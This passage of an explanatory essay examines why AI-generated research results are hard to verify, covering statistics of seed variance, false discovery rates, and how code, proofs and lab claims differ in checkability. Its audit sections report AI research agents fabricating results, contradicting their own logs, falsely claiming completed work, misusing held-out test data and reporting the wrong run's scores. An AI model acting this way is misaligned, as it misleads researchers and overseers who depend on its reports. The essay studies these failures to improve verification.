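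Anthropic grants that more computing power and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that progress would then require a new idea, though it considers a stall unlikely. Judgment about next steps is more likely to improve than judgment about which projects to choose, because a debugging session often reveals within hours whether a suggestion was right, and companies can build training examples from their records of many thousands of sessions. No comparable record exists for choosing projects. A rise in the 20% figure would be an early sign of broader judgment, since a model can improve on a strong researcher's good decisions only by seeing something the researcher missed.

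## Why does a machine-learning result take so much work to check?

The agent on the data-filter project reported 42.0% with the filter and 41.2% without it. Before the team relies on this result, someone has to rule out at least six faults that could have produced the same gain.

| Fault | How it could produce the 0.8-point gain | What the checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The filtered model happened to get a lucky seed | Train both models again with other seeds |
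| Weak baseline | The agent tuned the training settings for the filtered text and reused them for the raw text | Tune both models equally, and try a simple rival such as removing pages at random |
| Leaked test data | Some benchmark questions are in the training text and make up a larger share of it after filtering | Search the training text for the questions |
| Bug in the evaluation | The scoring script counts blank answers as correct, and the filtered model leaves more blanks | Read the script and mark a sample of answers by hand |
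| Selective reporting | The agent tried five benchmarks and reported the one that favored the filter | Read the logs of every run, including the ones missing from the report |
| True number, false explanation | The filtered model is better, but for a reason unrelated to repeated lines | Run an experiment that isolates the cause |

A checker can stop after finding one of these faults, but has to rule out all of them to vouch for the result. That work ranges from reading a short script to retraining the models.

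A baseline can be weak even when no one intends to mislead. An agent may spend thirty runs tuning its own method and none tuning the baseline. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), which compares published gains with the scores of simple methods, recommends giving simple baselines the same tuning budget as the new method.

Test data can also leak without any test question entering the training text. If the agent tries twenty versions of the filter and keeps the one with the best test score, it has used the test to choose the filter, and the score no longer shows how well the filter would do on new questions. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this in two automated research systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. They took five candidate studies from a project and reversed the test scores, so that the study with the best training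 results had the worst test result. Both systems still tended to select the studies with high test scores, even when the other results were weak.

A check can miss an error if it relies on the same faulty source as the work it checks. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions in two settings, but its launch script included only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment had finished, and took the list of expected experiments from the launch script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

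Even a perfect replication can miss the last fault. Repetitive pages may also tend to be short, for instance, and removing short pages might help just as much. The team would get the same gain every time it repeated the experiment, but would apply the wrong rule to its next dataset. *RIDAR* (2026), a method for catching integrity problems in research agents, checks whether each causal explanation rests on an experiment that isolates the cause. Here, the team would have to train a third model after removing equally short pages without repeated lines from the text. Owen and Bye found that, in InnovationEval, Fable 5.1 presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little to the score.

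### How many runs are enough?

Two training runs that differ only in their seeds get different scores, because the seed affects things like the model's starting weights and the order of the training text. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares rerunning the same recipe to calibrating a ruler by measuring one object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length.

Suppose each model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds, so that about two runs in three land within half a point of the average. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of $0.5 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.7 points. A filter with no effect would show a gain of 0.8 points or more about 13% of the time, so the agent's result is only weak evidence that the filter works.

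It would be weaker still if the agent had trained the filtered model ten times and reported the best score. For ten runs with true mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score is

$$E[\text{best of 10}] \approx \mu + 1.54\,\sigma = \mu + 0.77 \text{ points}$$

If the filter does nothing, a single run of the unfiltered model scores $\mu$ on average, and the filter would still appear to gain 0.77 points, almost exactly what the agent reported. The reruns in InnovationEval inflated the agents' results in the same way.

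To find out whether a gain is real, the team has to train each model several times and compare the averages. The number of runs per model, or per "arm" of the comparison, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{0.95} + z_{0.80})^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.5^2 \times (1.645 + 0.842)^2}{0.5^2} \approx 12.4$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gain the team wants to be able to detect, here 0.5 points. The value 1.645 keeps the chance of accepting a useless filter at 5%, and 0.842 gives the team an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. The team therefore needs about 13 runs per arm, or 26 in all, where the agent made two. Halving the gain quadruples the number, so detecting a gain of a quarter of a point would take about 50 runs per arm.

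The spread can be much larger than this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With a slightly stricter test, detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 runs per arm, and detecting a 2-point gain, around the size of many published gains in that field, takes about 99.

Researchers can also underestimate the spread because the error bar they usually quote reflects the limited number of test questions, not how much the model would change if they trained it again. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variance from training was about twice as large as the variance from sampling questions. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) found in simulations of medical imaging studies that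 variation of only about 1% between seeds substantially raised the evidence needed to call one model better.

A change of seed can reverse a conclusion. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports on a self-improvement method that uses majority voting, tested with three seeds on the same 175 problems. With the first seed, the model learned to solve 20 new problems and lost the ability to solve 11. With the second it gained 19 and lost 29, and with the third it gained 18 and lost 24. A researcher who ran only the first seed would have reported an improvement, although the other two runs showed a net loss.

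The team may save some runs by using the same seeds for both arms and comparing the scores pair by pair. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that this helps when a seed that gives one arm a high score tends to give the other a high score too. If the correlation between the two arms were 0.5, about 7 pairs would give about the same precision as 13 unpaired runs per arm. With no correlation, pairing saves nothing. The correlation may be close to zero for the data filter, because removing pages changes which text the model sees at each step, even if the seed is the same.

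The team also needs to know the standard deviation to use the formula. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating it with a pilot of about ten seeds. The pilot alone takes several times as much training as the agent did for its original answer.

### What happens when most ideas don't work?

A sound test can still produce mostly false discoveries if most of the ideas tested are bad. Suppose agents propose 100 changes to the training text, and 5 of them bring a real gain of half a point. The team tests each one with 13 runs per arm. It detects 80% of the 5 good ideas, which is 4, and accepts 5% of the 95 useless ones, which is 4.75. Of the 8.75 accepted results, only 46% are real.

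The share of accepted results that are real falls as the ideas get worse. If only 1 idea in 100 works, the same test accepts on average 0.8 real improvements and nearly 5 false ones for every 100 tested, so about 14% of the accepted results are real. Testing more of the agents' ideas can lower the share in this way, because the extra ideas are unlikely to be as good as the few an experienced researcher would have picked first.

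The hit rates in this example are invented, but low rates are realistic for automated search. Karpathy's agent kept about 20 changes from 700 experiments. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions CodeScientist, a system that ran hundreds of experiments and returned 19 candidate discoveries, 6 of which passed validation.

Instead of applying a stricter test to all 100 ideas, the team can repeat the same test with new seeds on the eight or nine that passed. On average, 3.2 of the 4 real improvements would pass again, but only 0.24 of the 4.75 false ones, so 93% of the ideas that passed both rounds would be real. The second round would need about 230 training runs, compared with 2,600 in the first, but the team would lose almost one more real improvement.

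But this only removes errors due to chance. A leaked benchmark or a faulty scoring script would raise the same useless idea's score in both rounds. Someone still has to inspect the code and data behind each surviving idea, however much computing power is available.

### What good writing hides

Few readers can check a paper this thoroughly, so they look for warning signs. Confused explanations, inconsistent notation and a poor grasp of earlier work have often been useful ones, because someone who wrote carelessly might also have run the experiments carelessly. Language models make these signs less reliable because they can describe a flawed experiment as clearly as a sound one.

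The reviews of papers from FARS, a system that carries out machine-learning projects from idea to manuscript, fit this pattern. On a scale from 1 to 4, human reviewers gave the papers an average of 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast. An AI reviewer rated papers from five systems, and the systems' average scores ranged from 2.5 to 3.1 for clarity but only from 1.1 to 2.3 for soundness. Presentation is still of some use as a cue, since FARS papers with better presentation tended to get higher overall ratings, but contribution and soundness tracked those ratings more closely.

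*AI for Auto-Research* warns that errors in code or interpretation can carry over into a paper, where a polished narrative may hide them. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an AI reviewer reading only the paper could not tell if an agent had made up all its ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method at a time. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological faults in AI-generated research, it was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

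Checkers therefore need the files behind the paper, but often can't get them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 24 automated research systems, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. With the code alone, a checker could see how the data filter works but not whether the agent trained the filtered model once or ten times.

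### When the check costs as much as the experiment

Even a gain that passes all these checks may apply only to small models. A small model might waste much of its limited capacity on repetitive pages, while a larger one learns the repetition quickly and gets something useful from the rest of the page. The larger model may also need more text, so removing pages could hurt it. Running more seeds on small models would not reveal either problem. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, a method that had worked well on small models brought no significant improvement to Claude Sonnet 4.

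The direct check is to train the large model with and without the filter. The compute needed for a training run grows roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs about 100 times as much. If one small run takes one unit of compute, the 26 small runs take 26 units and a single pair of large runs takes 200. Repeating the large comparison with 13 runs with the filter and 13 without would take 2,600 units.

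Checking a machine-learning result takes another experiment of the same size, whereas a person can usually check an image or a short program by inspecting it. A team that has the resources for only one large run can't measure how much large runs vary by chance.

In practice, the team would probably test the filter on two or three smaller models and see whether the gain holds steady, grows or shrinks with size. This takes much less compute, but the team has to predict the gain for larger models instead of measuring it. Someone has to judge how far to trust the trend, which may not be tested until the final training run.

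### What audits of AI-written papers have found

Several research teams have compared AI-written papers with the code and records behind them. *MLR-Bench* (2025), one of the earlier audits, found coding agents that failed to run an experiment and generated simulated results instead, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. According to Lee and colleagues, MLR-Bench found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of the coding agents' tasks.

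The three larger audits in the table below date from 2026. Lee and colleagues had nine agents write follow-up papers on 15 open problems in computational science, some of them in machine learning. Tang and colleagues recruited experts to review the output of FARS and gave them access to its code, logs and raw results. Meng and colleagues audited five systems, including their own, on tasks such as scheduling database transactions.

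| Audit | Sample | Unsupported results | Text and code disagree | Misuse of test data or scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 135 papers | 85 had numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 falsely claimed completed work | 90 papers | 23 used held-out data during development |
| Tang and colleagues | 282 reviews of 140 papers | 21 reviews described fabricated results | 22 reviews described invented methods or baselines | No separate count |
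| Meng and colleagues | 75 papers, 60 with scores that could be rerun | 18 of 60 scores did not match | 36 of 75 papers | 11 of 75 broke the rules of the task |

The auditors used different standards, so these counts can't be combined into a single error rate. In Lee and colleagues' audit, one failed item was enough to fail a paper, and 114 of the 135 papers failed. Tang and colleagues' reviewers formally flagged integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers.

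The result also depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents being tested. It did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the same papers with Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 12 of them, while Astra had passed 6. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest, so Astra's lead does not seem to be simple favoritism. Most of the other agents had no papers pass. Faults of this kind have therefore become much rarer in at least one leading model, though four of Astra's 15 papers still failed.

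Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found that, in a typical mistake, the agent had done something close to what it described. For example, it claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten seeds where it had run nine. The researchers then traced individual numbers by hand in 18 of the papers and found 53 results without proper support. Six had no source in the agent's files. The other 47 were real numbers from those files, but they belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. In one case, the agent had reported a score from the baseline as the score of its new method.

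This makes checking harder than if the agents had invented the numbers. Searching the files for 42.0% would expose a made-up score, but not a real score from the wrong run. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The checker has to find out which run produced each number and whether that is the run the text describes.

Meng and colleagues found a similar problem with The AI Scientist v2. In one project, the system's final program scored 22.79, but the paper it wrote reported 25.39, the score of a variant it had tested during the project. Four of the system's seven failed score checks involved numbers from the wrong stage of the project. At least one of the wrong numbers made the result look worse, which suggests that the errors came from confusion as well as a bias toward better results.

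Meng and colleagues' comparison between systems deserves some caution. They work at Google and designed the audit alongside ScientistOne, the system that performed best. They also had to adapt the rival systems to tasks those systems were not built for, and they say this explains many of the rule violations by The AI Scientist v2.

### Human papers have these faults too

People also publish wrong numbers, weak comparisons and inaccurate descriptions of their methods. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective errors in 2,500 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.66 errors per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. People checked 316 of the flagged errors and confirmed 263. The checker also missed 40% of the errors that the researchers had planted in other papers, so the true average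 is probably higher.

Most of these errors were minor, such as a mistyped formula. Between 24% and 36% of the papers, depending on the venue, had at least one error that might affect how a reader interprets or reproduces the work. Because GPT-5 had only the papers, it could not count cases where the code did not match the text's description.

*Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) compared papers and code from 44 bioinformatics projects and found an inconsistency rate of 22.4%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) discusses a paper from a Nature-family journal in which the researchers said they had tested their model on 1,000 random divisions of the data, but their code used 68 fixed ones. Weak baselines are common too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster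 than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers had understated how well the standard methods performed.

People can also attribute a real example to the wrong source. Meng and colleagues report that one of ScientistOne's own papers described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" when the code was a simple fixed procedure. Google's summary of the work, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), gives the same phrase as an example of what the rival systems wrote.

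*PaperDoctor* (2026), an AI system that tries to rerun the experiments in papers, provides the closest thing to a direct comparison. It planned how to reproduce individual results from highly rated International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) papers and from AI-written papers.

| Papers | Plans | Ran | Matched the reported number | Matches as a share of all plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 167 | 132 | 19 | 11% |
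| AI-written | 86 | 18 | 13 | 15% |

The AI-written papers were much harder to rerun, but once an experiment ran, its result usually matched. This doesn't show that they were more reliable, because only 18 of their experiments ran, and those may have been the simplest. Some of the ICML mismatches may also come from missing instructions or from PaperDoctor's mistakes. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that published human work is nearly free of errors, and an audit of errors in AI-written papers alone can't show that people would have made fewer.

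AI-written research should be easier to check than human research in one respect, because an agent's software can save every command, failed run and intermediate result. Human researchers rarely publish such complete records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace individual numbers only because Lee and colleagues had released the agents' full working files.

The comparison with human papers doesn't reduce the work of checking a paper, though, and agents can greatly increase the amount of checking needed. FARS wrote 166 papers in 17 days for about $1,120 each. Fifty-five volunteers then spent just over three weeks reviewing them and did not get to 26.

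## Why are images and formal proofs easier to check than scientific claims?

A person who asks an image generator for a red bicycle can reject a bad picture in a second or two. A computer can check a mathematical proof that only a few specialists could follow. But volunteers could not review the FARS papers as fast as the system wrote them.

Five properties of an output explain most of the difference: how long a check takes, how much expertise it needs, whether people agree on a standard, whether errors are visible in the output itself, and whether the checker needs outside evidence, for example from an experiment. The ratings below are rough and apply to typical cases.

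| Output | Time to check | Expertise needed | Agreed standard? | Do errors show? | Consult the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image that only has to look good | Seconds | None | No, the viewer's taste decides | Usually | No |
| Interface | Minutes | Little, for the parts a user sees | Partly | Many do, but not faults in storage or security | Sometimes, by watching real users |
| Prose | Minutes to days | Depends on the subject | For facts, less so for style | Clumsy writing does, false statements don't | Yes, for factual statements |
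| Code | Seconds to run tests, hours to review | A programmer's | Tests, plus each project's own conventions | Crashes do, many bugs don't | Sometimes, with real data and users |
| Formal proof | Usually seconds to hours of computing, plus time to read the theorem | A specialist's, to read the theorem | Yes, the rules of logic | A computer finds any invalid step | No |
| Machine-learning claim | Hours to months | A researcher's | Partly | Rarely | Yes, through new training runs |
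| Laboratory claim | Weeks to years | A specialist's, with equipment | Partly | Rarely | Yes, through new experiments |

Someone checking an image or a formal proof already has everything the check requires, though learning to read a formal theorem can take years and judging an image takes no training. A scientific claim such as "the filter improves language-model training" contains none of the evidence for it, so a checker has to go back to the training runs and probably do more of them.

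The time needed to check prose depends on what it asserts. A reader can tell in a minute whether a cover letter sounds right, but a research report may contain hundreds of factual statements. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. If a 20-page report makes ten factual statements per page and each takes two minutes to look up, the reader needs nearly seven hours. Skipping some is risky. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on Google's research agent Co-Scientist, warns in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) that one "hallucinated claim on page 10" can invalidate an entire output.

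### What a glance can settle

In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, Srinivasan argues that AI is "better for visuals than verbals". He means that it is better for images and video than for text, and better for a program's frontend, which users see, than for its backend. People can verify an image or an interface by eye, whereas long passages of generated text or code take a lot of effort to read. On this argument, a model could write excellent code and still save a company little time, because someone would have to read all of it.

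Karpathy has applied the same idea to how people should work with AI systems. *Karpathy Software 3.0 Talk*, lennxa's notes on one of his lectures, reports that verification is the bottleneck because AI systems now generate much of the work while people verify it. Graphical interfaces help because people take in pictures faster than text. Asking for small changes that a person can fully understand, instead of a thousand altered lines at once, also helps. Pike (2026), in *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out*, quotes Karpathy's explanation that about a third of the brain handles vision and acts as a "10-lane superhighway" for information.

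This is good advice for some research tasks. The agent on the data-filter project could show fifty of the deleted pages side by side, with the repeated lines in color. Someone on the team would probably notice within a minute that the filter was deleting song lyrics. Reading the filter's code would take longer and might not reveal the problem, since a rule about repeated lines can look reasonable to someone who isn't thinking about song choruses.

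Pictures are quick to check partly because people can take them in at a glance, and partly because the person who wants the picture also judges it. If someone wants an illustration for a talk, a picture that pleases them has succeeded. They don't need to write down a standard in advance, because they can recognize what they want when they see it. The filter team, however, can't tell whether the filter works from whether they like the result.

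A picture is much harder to check by eye when it has to be true as well as pleasing. A viewer can't tell from a realistic photograph of a flooded street whether the flood happened, and to find out they need the original file, other photographs or someone who was there. Better image generators make fakes harder to spot because they no longer produce the odd hands and garbled signs that used to give them away.

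Charts have the same weakness. Suppose the agent draws its two benchmark scores as bars and starts the vertical axis at 41.0%. The bar for the unfiltered model is then 0.2 points tall and the bar for the filtered model is 1.0, five times as tall, although the scores differ by less than one percentage point. A careful reader can catch this by checking the axis, but could not tell from the chart whether the scoring script was faulty.

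Interfaces fall in between. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. That is true of uploading a photograph, but a visitor can't see whether the site stores passwords safely or could handle a million users at once. Srinivasan's advice therefore works best for the parts of a program where appearance is most of what matters.

Checks that people find easy can also be hard to delegate to an AI system. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a question counted as correct only if they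 answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols, perhaps because a model that has misread the picture will reason from the wrong facts.

The 73% is a share of the models' mistakes, not the rate at which they fail visual questions. Kelly and colleagues also deliberately looked for weaknesses, keeping an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The result shows what kind of easy question still causes trouble, but it is weak evidence of how often a model would misread an ordinary picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in models, on tasks ranging from reading text to following objects.

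Small error rates add up when an AI system checks many pictures. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 22% chance of checking 50 pictures without an error. The agents in the fruit-fly study had similar trouble when they looked at pictures of their own tracks. Srinivasan's ranking of visuals over text is about human checkers and may not hold for AI ones.

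### Code that passes its tests

A test suite checks code quickly and automatically by running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. For the data filter, one test might confirm that the program removes a page with 31% repeated lines, and another that it keeps a page with 29%. Passing shows that the program handles those pages correctly, but the people who maintain the program usually want more than that.

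METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from twelve open-source software projects. Automatic tests decide whether an agent has fixed each problem. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models and said which they would accept, or "merge". METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI system had written each fix.

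The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Some of the disagreement is therefore about taste, or about standards that have since changed. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes approved would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than their automatic test scores, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

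The maintainers rejected some fixes for bad style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which automatic tests of behavior can't detect. They rejected others because they broke unrelated code or didn't solve the original problem. The second group is more serious because the code had passed the tests but, in the maintainers' judgment, didn't work.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR had to extrapolate these figures because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, but it considers the large gap between the two kinds of estimate robust.

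It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainer approval is growing. Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR calls this weak evidence. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single try, while a human programmer usually gets comments on a first attempt and revises it. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the agents were incapable of more. The comparison also favors the agents in one way, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore whether the agents had written proper tests of their own.

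The study is also getting old, since its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, no longer measures progress at the frontier, partly because its tests have flaws and partly because models may have seen the answers in training (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). But newer models showed a similar contrast in METR's November tests, where they improved on some tasks but designed no AI evaluations that METR found useful.

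### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker is much stricter than a test suite, because a test suite runs a program on only some inputs, while a proof that a statement holds for all numbers covers every number. The best-known proof checker is Lean, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes as a programming language that allows a computer to check proofs. A mathematician or an AI system writes both the theorem and the proof in Lean, and a small program at its core checks that every step follows from earlier results and from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics.

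Even in school mathematics, Lean can reject a step that a human reader would accept. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) gives the example of a proof that no fraction multiplied by itself gives 2. The proof takes a fraction, names its top and bottom numbers, and tries to show that they have no common factor. Lean underlines that last step in red. The fact is true of any fraction in lowest terms, but the code does not establish it in the form Lean requires.

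Lean lets an author mark a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry" or add new axioms. A checker can search for both automatically. If neither is present and Lean accepts the code, the formal theorem follows from the standard axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

People still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches what they meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 by definition. Lean would therefore accept a proof that $n - (n+1)$ is never negative for natural numbers, although in ordinary arithmetic it is always $-1$. The proof would be valid, but anyone who assumed ordinary subtraction would misunderstand what it had proved. Someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean has to check the theorem and the definitions it uses for such mismatches.

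Checking what a formal theorem states is usually much less work than checking its whole proof. A theorem about fractions may take one line to state. A theorem about fluids takes more, because the reader also has to check the formal definition of a solution. But the proof may run to hundreds of pages, and no one has to read them to be sure the theorem is true.

AI systems produced a lot of such mathematics in late 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, many with Lean proofs. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an efficient program can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. Kelly and colleagues also mention Lean-checked work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe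 how fluids move, and on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, such as writing a plus instead of a minus. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. These were only the mistakes found within a day, so three out of 722 is not an error rate.

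A complete Lean proof of the same argument could not have contained this error, because the steps after it would not have followed. OpenAI had warned readers about manuscripts without such proofs. Fortnow quotes a note in the collection that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A wrong sign, like the wrong number in a machine-learning paper, does not make the surrounding prose less fluent.

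A manuscript's main result may be unchecked even if Lean accepts the accompanying code. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count from the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, which looked at 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the main result, but a reader could easily assume it had because the paper came with Lean code.

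An AI system usually writes a proof in ordinary mathematical English and then translates it into Lean. If a step in the English proof is wrong, the system may replace it with a different step that Lean accepts, without flagging the change. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe this problem in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* and say that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work has this kind of mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof.

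A gap in the written proof matters less if you only want to know whether the theorem is true, because the Lean proof establishes that as long as the formal theorem is the right one. But the gap matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to learn the method and use it elsewhere, because the written version may be the only one a person can reasonably study.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text. Resolving the ambiguities in written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result doesn't prevent a specialist from confirming that a particular theorem has the right meaning, much as programmers can often tell that a particular program will stop.

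Without a formal proof, experts have to do the checking. OpenAI reports that when one of its models disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. In February 2026, OpenAI tried the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. A model running for a few hours can therefore create weeks of work for the few people who know the subject.

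Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the article in Proofs and Prompts, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied the argument and convinced himself. Most people who use mathematics have never met this standard for the theorems they rely on. But reading a proof used to be a way to find out both that a theorem is true and why, and Lean speeds up only the first. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", with AI systems producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

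Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or gives proper credit. In August 2026, some mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had handled ten AI-generated results, as Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The Leiden Declaration, which mathematicians had published that June, already listed missing attribution among the risks of AI, along with convincing proofs that contain an almost invisible error. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Formal checking can remove the invisible errors, but someone still has to search the literature to settle questions of credit.

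### Why experiments set the pace in the laboratory

Researchers can't determine whether a drug works using a formal language alone, because the answer depends on what happens in cells and people. Google DeepMind argues that this creates a validation bottleneck, in which agents can easily generate many ideas but testing them remains slow and expensive.

Co-Scientist's best-known example concerns how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working this out. In 2024, before publishing the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days, the system returned five possible explanations. Its top-ranked explanation was the one his team had reached, that some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species.

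Google DeepMind says that having this idea at the start would have saved the team years. That may well be right, but the team's decade of work included experiments that the system did not do in its two days. Penadés could recognize the correct explanation because of those experiments. A laboratory new to the problem would have received five plausible explanations and had to test them.

In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. Only the experiment could show which of the five to pursue. Those two would still need further testing, because a drug that works on liver cells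 in a dish may fail or do harm in a patient.

Both stories are successes that the company behind Co-Scientist chose to tell, so they can't show how often the system's suggestions are right. They do support the narrower claim that an AI system can sometimes propose a very good hypothesis in a field where checking one takes years.

Robots can relieve part of the bottleneck. Suppose testing each of five hypotheses requires growing a cell culture for three months. A laboratory with room for one culture would need fifteen months, while an automated laboratory with room for five would need three. More robots would let the laboratory test more hypotheses, but the first result would still take three months. Google DeepMind writes that automation "cannot rush nature's clock". Automated laboratories are also expensive, at an early stage, and suitable only for some fields. The company has a stake in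 this argument because it invests in such laboratories and wants governments to fund more of them, but that doesn't affect the point about growing cells.

Some claims take even longer to check, such as Wei's example of a new diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose the diet in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it improved the health of the general population. Researchers would need to follow many people, because health varies for many other reasons, and they could not speed up the diet's effects.

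Machine-learning research avoids most of these delays because nothing has to grow, and a team with enough chips can do all 26 small training runs for the data filter at once. Google DeepMind counts computer science, along with mathematics, among the fields where researchers can validate ideas inside a computer. But machine-learning results are harder to check than proofs. Lean gives the same result every time it checks a proof, while two training runs can give different results because of their seeds. And a result from small models may not apply to the large model the team cares about, whereas a proof covers every case it mentions.

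### Does AI improve fastest where checking is easy?

Wei draws a prediction from such differences, which he calls the verifier's law. It holds that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. By verifiable, he means that a task has five properties:

- People agree on which solutions are good.
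- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The check closely tracks the real quality of a solution.
- The check can rank solutions as better or worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, where fast, accurate scores let a model learn more in the same time. Karpathy likewise calls verifiability the best predictor of what AI will learn to do, in a November 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). His test is whether a model can practice a task, for which it must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each.

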